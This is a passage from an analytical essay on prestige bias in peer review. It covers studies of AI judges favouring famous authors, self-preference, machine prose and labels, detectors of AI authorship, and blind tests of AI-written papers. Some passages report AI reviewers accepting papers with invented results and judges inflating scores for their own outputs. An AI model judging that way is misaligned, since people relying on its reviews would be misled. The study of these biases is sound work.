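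*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared reviewers who saw authors' names and affiliations with reviewers who did not. The researchers randomly split the programme committee of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, into these two groups and sent each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They then estimated how likely a reviewer who saw the names was to recommend acceptance, given the blind reviewers' opinion of the same paper. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review would therefore have a 35% chance with a famous author and a 41% chance with an author from a top company. Average scores in the two groups were about the same, so seeing names did not make reviewers kinder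 overall.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can find a bias where none exists. One reason is that blind scores are a noisy measure of quality. At WSDM, the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, the blind scores capture only part of that advantage, and the statistical model attributes the rest to the name, even if reviewers who saw the name ignored it. Bidding for papers to review may also cause false alarms. Reviewers who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and leaned towards those from top institutions, so some may have been assigned papers by authors whose work they already liked.

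Experiments that give every reader the same paper don't need to measure its quality. Kanu Okike and colleagues (2016), whose study Tomkins and colleagues describe, invented a manuscript about training surgeons to communicate better in the operating room and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers, and 119 completed a review. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not.

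Huber and colleagues (2022) also varied which name appeared on a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known early-career researcher, and sent it to 3,300 potential reviewers. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22.6% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw the novice's. This order is what one would expect if reviewers who see no name assume an author of average standing. Hiding the names therefore helped the novice and hurt the laureate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues doubt that the effect would be as large in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake.

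### Trials that found little effect

Several other trials found no clear effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools six randomised trials of blinding at biomedical journals. Hiding names made no clear difference to the quality of reports or to how often reviewers recommended rejection. The rejection result comes from only 564 manuscripts, and its estimated odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.50) is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

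The economist Rebecca Blank ran a bigger trial at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, randomly assigning 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions but hurt those in the middle. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say it modestly helped authors from lower-ranked institutions, which is hard to reconcile with the first account. Researchers have also disagreed about the database conference SIGMOD, which went double-blind in 2001. One analysis found no change in how often senior authors had papers accepted, but a second analysis of the same data found one. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are scarce, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

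In Fiona Godlee's trial, names made little difference to how many planted errors reviewers found. This suggests that some of these results may be compatible, because a name can change what a reviewer recommends without affecting how many mistakes they find.

### Borderline papers at ICLR

Larger but less controlled evidence comes from ICLR, where review is double-blind but authors may post a preprint, a public version with their names on it, before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were near the acceptance threshold, where an area chair has to decide. At equal scores, chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint and 0.2 points for papers without one. A stricter statistical test could not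 distinguish the overall gap in these years from chance, but the 2026 submissions showed a gap of 2.8 points that passed the test.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether chairs had held lesser-known authors to a higher standard. If so, only those authors' stronger papers would have been accepted, and these should have drawn more citations than others with the same scores. They drew fewer, and so did the rejected papers by lesser-known authors. Perhaps the chairs used the institution as a rough guide to quality, and it was accurate. But famous institutions may also attract citations regardless of a paper's merit, and citation counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

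Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, also found a small effect on reviewers' scores across more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the authors' institutional standing even without a preprint, and rose slightly faster with one. From the lowest standing to the highest, the extra rise with a preprint was at most about 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It made the most difference to borderline papers, where small changes decide acceptance.

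Authors' names therefore change verdicts, especially when readers are unsure, but the size of the effect varies greatly between studies. It is still unclear whether names also make verdicts more accurate, because the only evidence on that is the citation evidence from ICLR.

### AI judges shown the same paper under different names

Experiments like these are much easier to run with AI judges, because a model can review the same paper thousands of times with no memory of earlier reviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 330 economics papers to four models, attaching prominent economists' names, random names, one of six universities or nothing. All four models rated papers higher when the listed author was from MIT or Harvard, and three of the four favoured prominent economists. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher on a six-point scale when they carried a prominent male economist's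 name. This increase was larger than the estimated difference between papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found smaller effects. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten articles from the journal *PNAS*, with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a little-known public university in the same state. The little-known universities lowered quality scores by 1% or less and raised reviewers' rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. All ten articles had passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection and the affiliation could have little effect. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), by contrast, telling two models that a paper came from a "lesser-known institution" lowered its score by 0.72 points on average, while "world-leading lab" raised it by 0.25.

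A final score can hide some of the bias. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers. One small model, Ministral 8B, was shown accepted papers attributed to either a highly ranked or a lower-ranked university, and it gave both versions the same whole-number rating in 94% of comparisons. The study also averaged all the ratings the model might have given, weighting each by its probability. On this finer measure, the version from the highly ranked university scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the version from the lower-ranked one in 27%.

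Most of the newer models tested show the same bias. Zhao and colleagues gave 600 ICLR submissions to three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They described the author as less established, mid-career, or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on the ICLR scale when the author was described as the senior researcher rather than the less established one. Giving the models the main text instead of only the abstract narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to just 0.32, so a shortage of text explains little of the bias.

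Deleting the author line may not hide who wrote a paper, because a model may recognise the work. Before Howell and colleagues disguised the titles and abstracts of their ten papers, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of them.

### When a name is evidence

An author's affiliation can be evidence about a paper's soundness even when the text is the same. Howell and colleagues call the effect of affiliation a bias because the text was identical each time, so the affiliation could add no information about the work. But a reader who sees only one version still has to judge things the text leaves open, such as whether the authors ran the experiment as they describe. If authors at one institution are more reliable on such points, a sensible reader would give identical papers different chances of being sound. Showing that a reader relies too heavily on the name would require knowing how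 often each group's papers turn out to be good.

Bayes' rule gives the right weight if those rates are known. Suppose 30% of papers from one group of laboratories are good, and 10% from another. A favourable review multiplies the odds that a paper is good by a factor that is larger when the reviewer is better at telling good papers from bad. If that factor is 3, the odds for a paper from the stronger group rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a 56% chance that it is good. For the weaker group, they rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance.

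| | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 30% | 10% |
| After a favourable review with a factor of 3 | 56% | 25% |
| After a favourable review with a factor of 50 | 96% | 85% |

Given the same review result, the odds that a paper is good are 3.9 times higher if it comes from the stronger group. The source changes the odds more than the weak review does, but much less than the strong review does. A paper from the weaker group that gets a favorable weak review has a 25% chance of being good, which is still lower than the 30% chance for an unread paper from the stronger group.

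Realistic reviews are probably closer to the weak end. If the imaginary reviewer accepts 80% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 2.7. The repliCATS groups sorted published claims correctly 84% of the time, which would give a factor of about 5 if they were equally good at recognising both kinds. They could also see the authors' names. With reviews of that strength, a manager who knows the two groups' rates and ignores them gives up about as much information as the review provides.

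She can still keep the reviewers blind to who wrote the paper and combine their verdict with the source herself. If they rate the paper higher because of its source and she then does the same, she counts the source twice. Blind reviewers are also less likely to agree merely because they all defer to the same famous name, which was Goldman's worry about counting experts.

### Fourie's model of certification and pedigree

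A verdict doesn't always show how much reading went into it. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, models a journal that receives more papers than its experts can read. A company whose AI agents write faster than its specialists read would be in the same position. In Fourie's main example, experts read a random quarter of the papers and never make a mistake. The journal either rejects the rest unread or puts them through a fast automatic screen that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Every accepted paper gets the same public stamp, so readers cannot tell which ones an expert has read. Readers of the published papers can see the author's pedigree (institution or track record), but the experts and the screen cannot.

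With the screen in use, a good paper earns the stamp 81% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time, so the stamp multiplies the odds by 5.4. Applying Fourie's formulas to the two groups above gives these chances that a paper is good:

| | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Journal rejects unread papers: stamped | 100% | 100% |
| Journal rejects unread papers: unstamped | 24% | 8% |
| Journal screens unread papers: stamped | 70% | 38% |
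| Journal screens unread papers: unstamped | 9% | 2% |

If only perfect experts award the stamp, pedigree adds no information. If the screen awards some of the stamps, a reader who ignores pedigree will trust stamped papers from the weaker group too much and those from the stronger group too little. The source therefore still matters to people who rely on the verdicts, even when the reviewers don't know it.

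Fourie's main result is about the value of the stamp, which he defines as the difference between a stamped and an unstamped paper's chance of being good. Rejecting papers unread keeps the share of good papers in the stamped pool higher. But it also leaves many good papers unstamped, which raises their share of the unstamped pool and reduces the difference. In the example, rejecting papers unread gives a more valuable stamp than screening them when fewer than 41% of all papers are good, and a less valuable one when more are.

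The screen may also lose its accuracy if authors can run it on their own papers first, because they can fix whatever it flags without improving the underlying work. If fixing is easy enough, every unread paper passes, and the stamp multiplies the odds that a paper is good by only 1.33. Stamped papers from the two groups would then be good 36% and 13% of the time, only slightly more than the original 30% and 10%.

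Fourie assumes that experts never err, but the planted errors that reviewers missed show that this is far from true. If experts could err, the 100% figures in the table would fall, and pedigree would matter in those cases too. Fourie also assumes that readers know how often each group produces good work, which is hard to find out.

### Where reputations mislead

Readers usually estimate those rates from publications, prizes and citations, which earlier readers awarded partly because of the author's name. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of already famous researchers to get most of the recognition for new work. If a name helps a paper get published, the publication adds to the record that makes the name impressive. The record can therefore exaggerate the difference between two groups, and a reader who applies Bayes' rule to it will repeat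 the exaggeration.

AI judges may start from even worse estimates. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for invented researchers. The model gave tenure far more often to researchers at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure in the United States is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model that gets such a basic fact backwards is unlikely to estimate accurately how often each institution's papers are sound.

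Relying on reputation also shuts out newcomers. Suppose the manager uses only results that are more likely than not to be sound, and a favourable review triples the odds that a result is sound. She won't use the weaker group's results, because only 10% of its papers are good and a favourable review raises that chance to just 25%. If the group's share of good papers rose to 40%, a favourable review would raise the chance to 67%, but she won't notice the improvement if nobody uses or repeats the group's work. To find out, she would have to pick some of its papers at random and check them much more thoroughly.

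A reputation earned on one kind of task may not carry over to another, as Sperber and colleagues' example of trusting Joan about Japanese prints implies. Howell and colleagues suggest that an author's affiliation is more informative in biology, where results depend on laboratories and technical staff, than in fields where readers can check a derivation or public data. Their evidence for this difference was weak.

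### A track record for an AI system

A researcher's name refers to one person, whose abilities usually change slowly. It is less obvious what an AI system's track record should be attached to. A company's name stays the same while its models change every few months. A version number is more precise, but the quality of the research also depends on the system's tools and instructions and on the people who directed it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 favoured famous authors but the closely related GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so the earlier model's record would have been a poor guide to the later one.

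The closest evidence on how AI judges use track records concerns human authors. All nine models that Vasu and colleagues tested tended to rate a paper higher when its author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none. But a publication count shows how often someone has satisfied reviewers, and an AI system could produce a hundred papers quickly.

Goldman's eclipse forecaster had a better kind of record, because anyone could eventually see whether the forecasts were right. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a list of its past claims that other people had since settled by replication, proof or practical use. The list would have to include the failures, since a company could otherwise show only the successes, and it would have to cover work similar to the research being judged. A hundred correct proofs would be weak evidence that a system can tell whether the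 cheating in an experiment resembles the cheating a later model would attempt.

One advantage AI systems have over people is that a new version can attempt many questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. If it gets 18 of 20 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it gets 90 of 100 right, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. These ranges assume that each answer is an independent test. If a version makes the same mistake on every task of a certain type, 100 answers provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests would. For fuzzy research, it also takes a long time to find out whether a paper was right, and the company may have retired the version that wrote it by then.

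A manager could carry over part of an older version's record. Suppose the old version was right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one has been right in 6 of 10. If she counts each old case as a tenth of a new one, the combined record is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The right discount depends on how well each version's record has predicted the next one's, which a company could check using its past releases.

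The monitor paper comes from a new version, and she has no settled results about monitors. The share of sound papers from such a source might be 10%, 30% or something else. If her specialists' approval multiplies the odds by 3, the paper's chance of being sound would be 25% if the share is 10% and 56% if it is 30%, and she cannot tell which applies. If a check multiplied the odds by 50, those chances would be 85% and 96%, and the missing track record would matter much less.

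## Whether AI authorship can be hidden, and what knowing it does

The manager deleted the author line from a paper written by a language model, hoping her three specialists would not know its source. But readers may work out the source of AI-generated research from the text. The third premise of the argument leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that readers either do not know the source or know it only through a label that distorts their verdict.

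### How well people recognise AI writing

People who often write with language models are much better at recognising AI prose than people who rarely do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to sort non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models had written the other half from the same headlines. The four people who rarely or never used models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing, although they felt confident. The other five, who often used models for writing, caught 93% of the AI articles and mistook 4% of the human ones for AI. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once, even though the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" some of the AI articles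 to disguise them.

The inexperienced readers took unusual words and a neutral tone for signs of AI, so they suspected many careful human writers. The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. But one of the five experienced readers, who relied too much on signs of informality, identified 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. Skill at recognising one model's writing may therefore not carry over to a newer model's.

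AI authorship might be harder to spot in scientific papers, because their conventions leave less room for personal style. *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at a 2023 conference on decision-making. 217 researchers each reviewed one abstract written by ChatGPT alongside their usual ones, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each abstract was to come from AI. They rated the AI abstracts about four points higher than the real ones. Individual ratings were less dependable, since two reviewers' ratings of the same abstract correlated at only 0.33.

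Knowing that one of their abstracts came from AI helped the reviewers. ChatGPT had also invented the studies it described, so they may have noticed implausible research rather than machine prose. They rated the AI abstracts 2.8 points lower for quality on a 0-to-10 scale, but we can't tell from the experiment whether poor quality made them suspicious or suspicion lowered their ratings.

### What detectors find

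Detectors are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. The manager already knows whether AI wrote it, so she doesn't need one. But if a detector works, the text must contain signs of its origin that a reader or an AI judge might also notice.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It also passed AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, at rates from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. A flag from Pangram is therefore strong evidence of AI writing, but a pass is only weak evidence that a human wrote the abstract. If AI had rewritten half the abstracts in a pool, between 21% and 31% of those that Pangram passed would be AI-rewritten.

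Mathematical proofs leave a writer even fewer choices of wording. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, removed proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had models write replacements from the rest of the paper. Pangram, working from text extracted from the PDF, caught only 32% of the proofs written by the most advanced models. A detector that Huang and colleagues trained on images of the page caught 92%, while wrongly flagging one human passage in a thousand. They ruled out the explanation that AI proofs are recognisable because they contain more errors. A sign of AI authorship can therefore be easy to detect and unrelated to whether the work is correct.

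Mixed authorship causes more trouble. The organisers of a NeurIPS track for position papers required humans to write the papers, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the detector Pangram found AI writing throughout 28% of the 969 submissions. The organisers rejected 178 papers outright and asked for evidence of human work, such as a version history, for another 123. They had first tested Pangram on ten human passages, and it flagged none after proofreading or other permitted edits. By contrast, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after light AI editing. Ten passages are too few to settle the matter, and the testers may have defined light editing differently. In the same study, more than 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts escaped detection after being "humanised".

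ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, applied his company's detectors to about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from the 2026 conference. AI had written more than half the text in 9% of the papers. The more AI text a paper contained, the lower its average score. This may be because authors who use AI to write their papers also take less care over the research, or because reviewers dislike the style. The scores can't separate these explanations.

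The detectors also classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, and scores were higher in reviews with more AI involvement. Anyone who treats recent conference scores as human judgments is therefore including AI judgments too.

### How AI judges treat machine prose

In the 2023 conference experiment, GPT-4 could not tell ChatGPT's abstracts from real ones, but that result is out of date. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave models a single document, without web access, and asked who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94% of the time. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

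Models can often identify which company's model or which person wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of the scientific preprints it was shown, all published after its training data ended.

These tests show what a model can do when asked about a text's source. A model asked only for a score may not use that ability. Early evidence that it does comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which distinguished between self-recognition (a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts) and self-preference (its tendency to favour its own outputs). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the study found that models did both, and that models that recognised their own outputs better also favoured them more.

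Later work questioned how much of this self-preference was bias. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures would have counted this justified preference as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to correct for this by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a reference verdict on the same answer, and identified text style as one influence on the remaining bias. Recognition still seems to matter, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference depended sharply on whether the judge identified an output as its own, above all on programming tasks.

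For research papers, the larger worry is that AI judges favour machine writing in general. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the researchers had the model predict the results. A DeepSeek model then reviewed all 200 papers. The AI paper beat its human counterpart in 66% of comparisons and lost in 26%. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers, even though their results were invented, and 49% of the human ones. A human reader with only the text might also have failed to notice that the results were invented.

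When human annotators compared 15 of these pairs, they preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Li and colleagues had picked the pairs in which the AI judge favoured the AI paper most strongly. The judge was most likely to be wrong on those pairs, so a random sample would probably have shown less disagreement between it and the annotators.

Their test of style alone is more informative. They had a model rephrase parts of the human papers without changing the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. That gain of 0.25 is almost as large as the original gap of 0.28 between AI and human papers. Polishing can't have made the results sounder, though it may have made some papers clearer, which a reviewer could fairly reward.

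*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and expert judgments of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The study had 105 researchers read pairs of anonymous reviews in their own areas and choose the better one. Human drafts won 77% of the decisive contests against AI drafts. The experts ranked human drafts first of ten sources for overall usefulness, but an AI judge ranked them eighth.

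The AI judge ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. It could apparently tell good AI reviews from bad ones, and made mistakes mainly when comparing them with human writing. Someone who tested the judge only on AI-written work would have found little wrong with it.

A second AI judge would not have exposed the problem either. Two AI judges agreed with each other about 75% of the time on overall usefulness, while the judge agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so their preference for human drafts was not just random variation. But it could still have come partly from a shared dislike of machine prose, just as Ana and Ben shared a taste for smooth prose. The drafts were unlabelled but kept their original style, which researchers who work on AI are likely to recognise.

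### What a label does on its own

To measure the effect of a label, an experimenter has to change the stated source and keep the work the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also removed writing style as a cue by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

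Chae and colleagues found that judges showed no overall preference for their own selections when these were unlabelled. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The researchers then took selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", regardless of its real source. The average score was 4.9 with the first description and 4.5 with the second. All ten judges favoured selections described as their own, and the real source made no significant difference. In this experiment, the label therefore distorted the scores without giving any information about quality.

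Chae and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with AI judges. In one, by Saraf and colleagues, judges scored blog posts higher with the label "Claude" and lower with the label "Gemini". In the other, by Marioriyad and colleagues, judges most preferred work labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's.

If these results carry over to research papers, an AI judge might score a paper higher for its machine-written prose and lower for an "AI-generated" label. Removing the label would then leave the bias towards machine-written prose with nothing to offset it. Replacing the author's name with "unknown" might not be neutral either, so leaving out the author line would be safer.

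The human readers in the studies of abstracts, papers and literature reviews saw no labels, so their preferences don't show how the manager's specialists would react to a paper labeled "AI-generated". To find out, someone would have to give readers the same paper and show the label to a randomly chosen group of them.

Even if human readers rated papers much lower when told that an AI wrote them, that would not prove the label had distorted their verdict. If AI papers are sound less often than human ones, the label is evidence about a paper, just as an author's institution can be. It distorts a verdict only if readers adjust by more or less than the real difference, which may change with every new model. So there is direct evidence that labels distort AI judges' verdicts, though not on research papers, and the same claim about human readers remains unproven.

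### Three meanings of "blind"

Experimenters may call a test blind when it meets any of three conditions:

- **Label removed:** nobody tells the judge who or what produced the work.
- **Style neutralised:** wording and formatting no longer differ between human and AI work.
- **Source hidden:** the judge cannot guess the source better than chance from anything in the work.

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new monitor, designs the tests and gives a model detailed notes to turn into a paper. Removing the authorship label is easy, but it is unclear whether the label should have said "human" or "AI". Even without the label, a specialist who recognises the prose as AI-written may assume that AI also had the idea.

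Detectors are no more help when AI writes up human ideas. In *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had models extract the main points from human peer reviews and write new reviews from them. The detectors Anchor and Fast-DetectGPT were each right about 90% of the time on reviews that were wholly human or wholly AI. But Anchor classed 4% of the new reviews as AI, while Fast-DetectGPT classed 91% as AI.

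An organiser could neutralise style by having one model rewrite every paper before the judges see it. The researcher's paper would then no longer stand out, because all the others would be in the same machine prose. But AI text can depart from what the authors meant, as the chairs of the NeurIPS track warned. Rewriting also leaves the ideas in place, and they can reveal their source too.

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that classifies documents by their ideas instead of their wording. It reduces each document to an outline of its claims and structure, and they trained it on paraphrased outlines so it could not rely on the original phrasing. When models wrote documents from full human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 7% as AI and Pangram flagged 92%. When the outlines came from AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96%. Of 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines,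 IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram flagged 8%. Most of the material was web pages and fiction, so IdeaLens may do worse on research papers.

It may be impossible to hide the source completely without changing the work. Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens counts among the signs of AI ideas details that would fit any similar subject, claims that go further than the evidence, and no mention of drawbacks. A reviewer should notice these too, because they are weaknesses in an argument. An organiser who edited them out to hide the source would also improve the paper that the judges were meant to assess. But an organiser can remove formatting habits, such as those that gave away the AI proofs, without changing the mathematics.

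To check whether the source was hidden, an experimenter can ask judges to guess it after they have given their verdicts. Of the four experiments below, only the one on conference abstracts asked judges to guess.

| Experiment | Label removed | Style neutralised | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shcherbiak and colleagues: conference abstracts | Yes | No | Not from human reviewers |
| Li and colleagues: full papers | Yes | No | Not tested |
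| Zhao and colleagues: literature reviews | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Chae and colleagues: story elements, without labels | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

The entry for the story elements is uncertain because a simple statistical program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges showed no sign of using that information, but nobody asked them to guess the model.

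The three experiments on research writing therefore removed only the label, as the manager has done. Her specialists probably read a lot of machine prose at work, so she should assume they will recognise it. She can ask each of them afterwards who they thought wrote the paper.

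## Blind and open tests of AI-generated papers, ideas and arguments

In 2025 the makers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, sent three of its papers to specialist reviewers without telling them which submissions were AI-generated. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call blind peer review "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of the system's work, since human researchers have to pass it too.

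### One paper out of three

Given a broad topic, the AI Scientist proposes ideas, drops those that look too much like published work, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop about the limits of deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and have a lower bar; this one accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold.

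The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), they never made the final decision and could in theory have rejected it. "Passed peer review" here means that the reviewers' average score was high enough.

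Lu and colleagues also helped to choose the papers by picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the code ran without errors and did what the paper proposed. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often the system does so, which is the base rate the manager needs. Because of the code check, the reviewers also saw only papers that had passed an inspection they could not have made from the text.

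The team reviewed the three papers itself, knowing their source, and held them to a stricter standard than the workshop required. It judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, mentions "embarrassing citation errors", such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. The team had an incentive to be lenient, so its criticism deserves some weight.

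Three papers are too few to say much about the system. If reviewers pass one of three, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, said that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at a venue that accepts 70% of papers. The test also removed only the label and left the machine-written prose, so reviewers who were watching for AI work may have guessed which papers were AI-generated.

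Later that year, the company Intology announced that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, a harder venue and a leading meeting on language processing. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five (ACL, 2025). According to Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025), the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%, and the company had submitted no other paper.

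Zochi had more human help than the AI Scientist. Intology's staff made the figures, fixed the formatting, verified all the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers. A workshop had also accepted an earlier version of the paper. So the reviewers were judging AI-generated research that people had checked and were defending. Intology holds that contributions "should be judged by their substance rather than their source", but part of the substance here came from its staff.

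### Failures that nobody reports

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object to any use of blind review as a test of AI systems. One of their reasons is that AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's makers, put the cost of a paper at around $140.

Suppose that each flawed paper has a chance *p* of passing review, and that a developer submits *n* of them. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

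1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Lu and colleagues give a false-acceptance rate of 17% for human reviewers at NeurIPS. With ten flawed papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The same figures from NeurIPS imply that a sound paper passes 48% of the time. That makes it possible to work out how much a reader learns about a system from hearing only that one of its papers got in:

| Papers submitted | At least one passes if all are flawed | At least one passes if all are sound | Odds that the system writes sound papers rise by a factor of |
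|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 48% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 84% | over 99% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 98% | over 99% | 1.0 |

An acceptance after one attempt is modest evidence for the system, but an acceptance after twenty attempts is almost none. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't judge how strong the evidence is.

The 17% is a rough figure. It comes from the 2021 experiment with two committees, where nobody knew which papers were actually flawed, so "flawed" here means rejected by the other committee. A workshop that accepts 70% of its submissions probably passes far more than 17% of the flawed ones. If it passed half, a developer who submitted three flawed papers would get at least one accepted 88% of the time. But extra attempts help less if all the papers share a flaw that reviewers either always notice or always miss.

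Hidden failures distort the system's record more than they distort the verdict on a particular paper. If the manager knew that 10% of an AI system's papers were sound, an acceptance would raise the odds that the accepted paper was sound by the same factor of 2.8, however many others the developer had submitted. But she usually doesn't know that percentage and would have to learn it from the record.

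The remedy is to announce submissions in advance and report every outcome. The AI Scientist's makers did this for the three papers they submitted, though they had filtered their papers before submitting. Intology says it submitted only one. The objection therefore applies less to these two tests than to future announcements from companies that don't say how many papers they submitted.

Kirgis and colleagues raise other objections that disclosure would not answer. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work on other topics. A reviewer with only a few hours and no stake in the question may never establish whether a finding is correct. The manager can address both problems because she chooses her specialists and can pay for their time.

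### Asking the people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues propose a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

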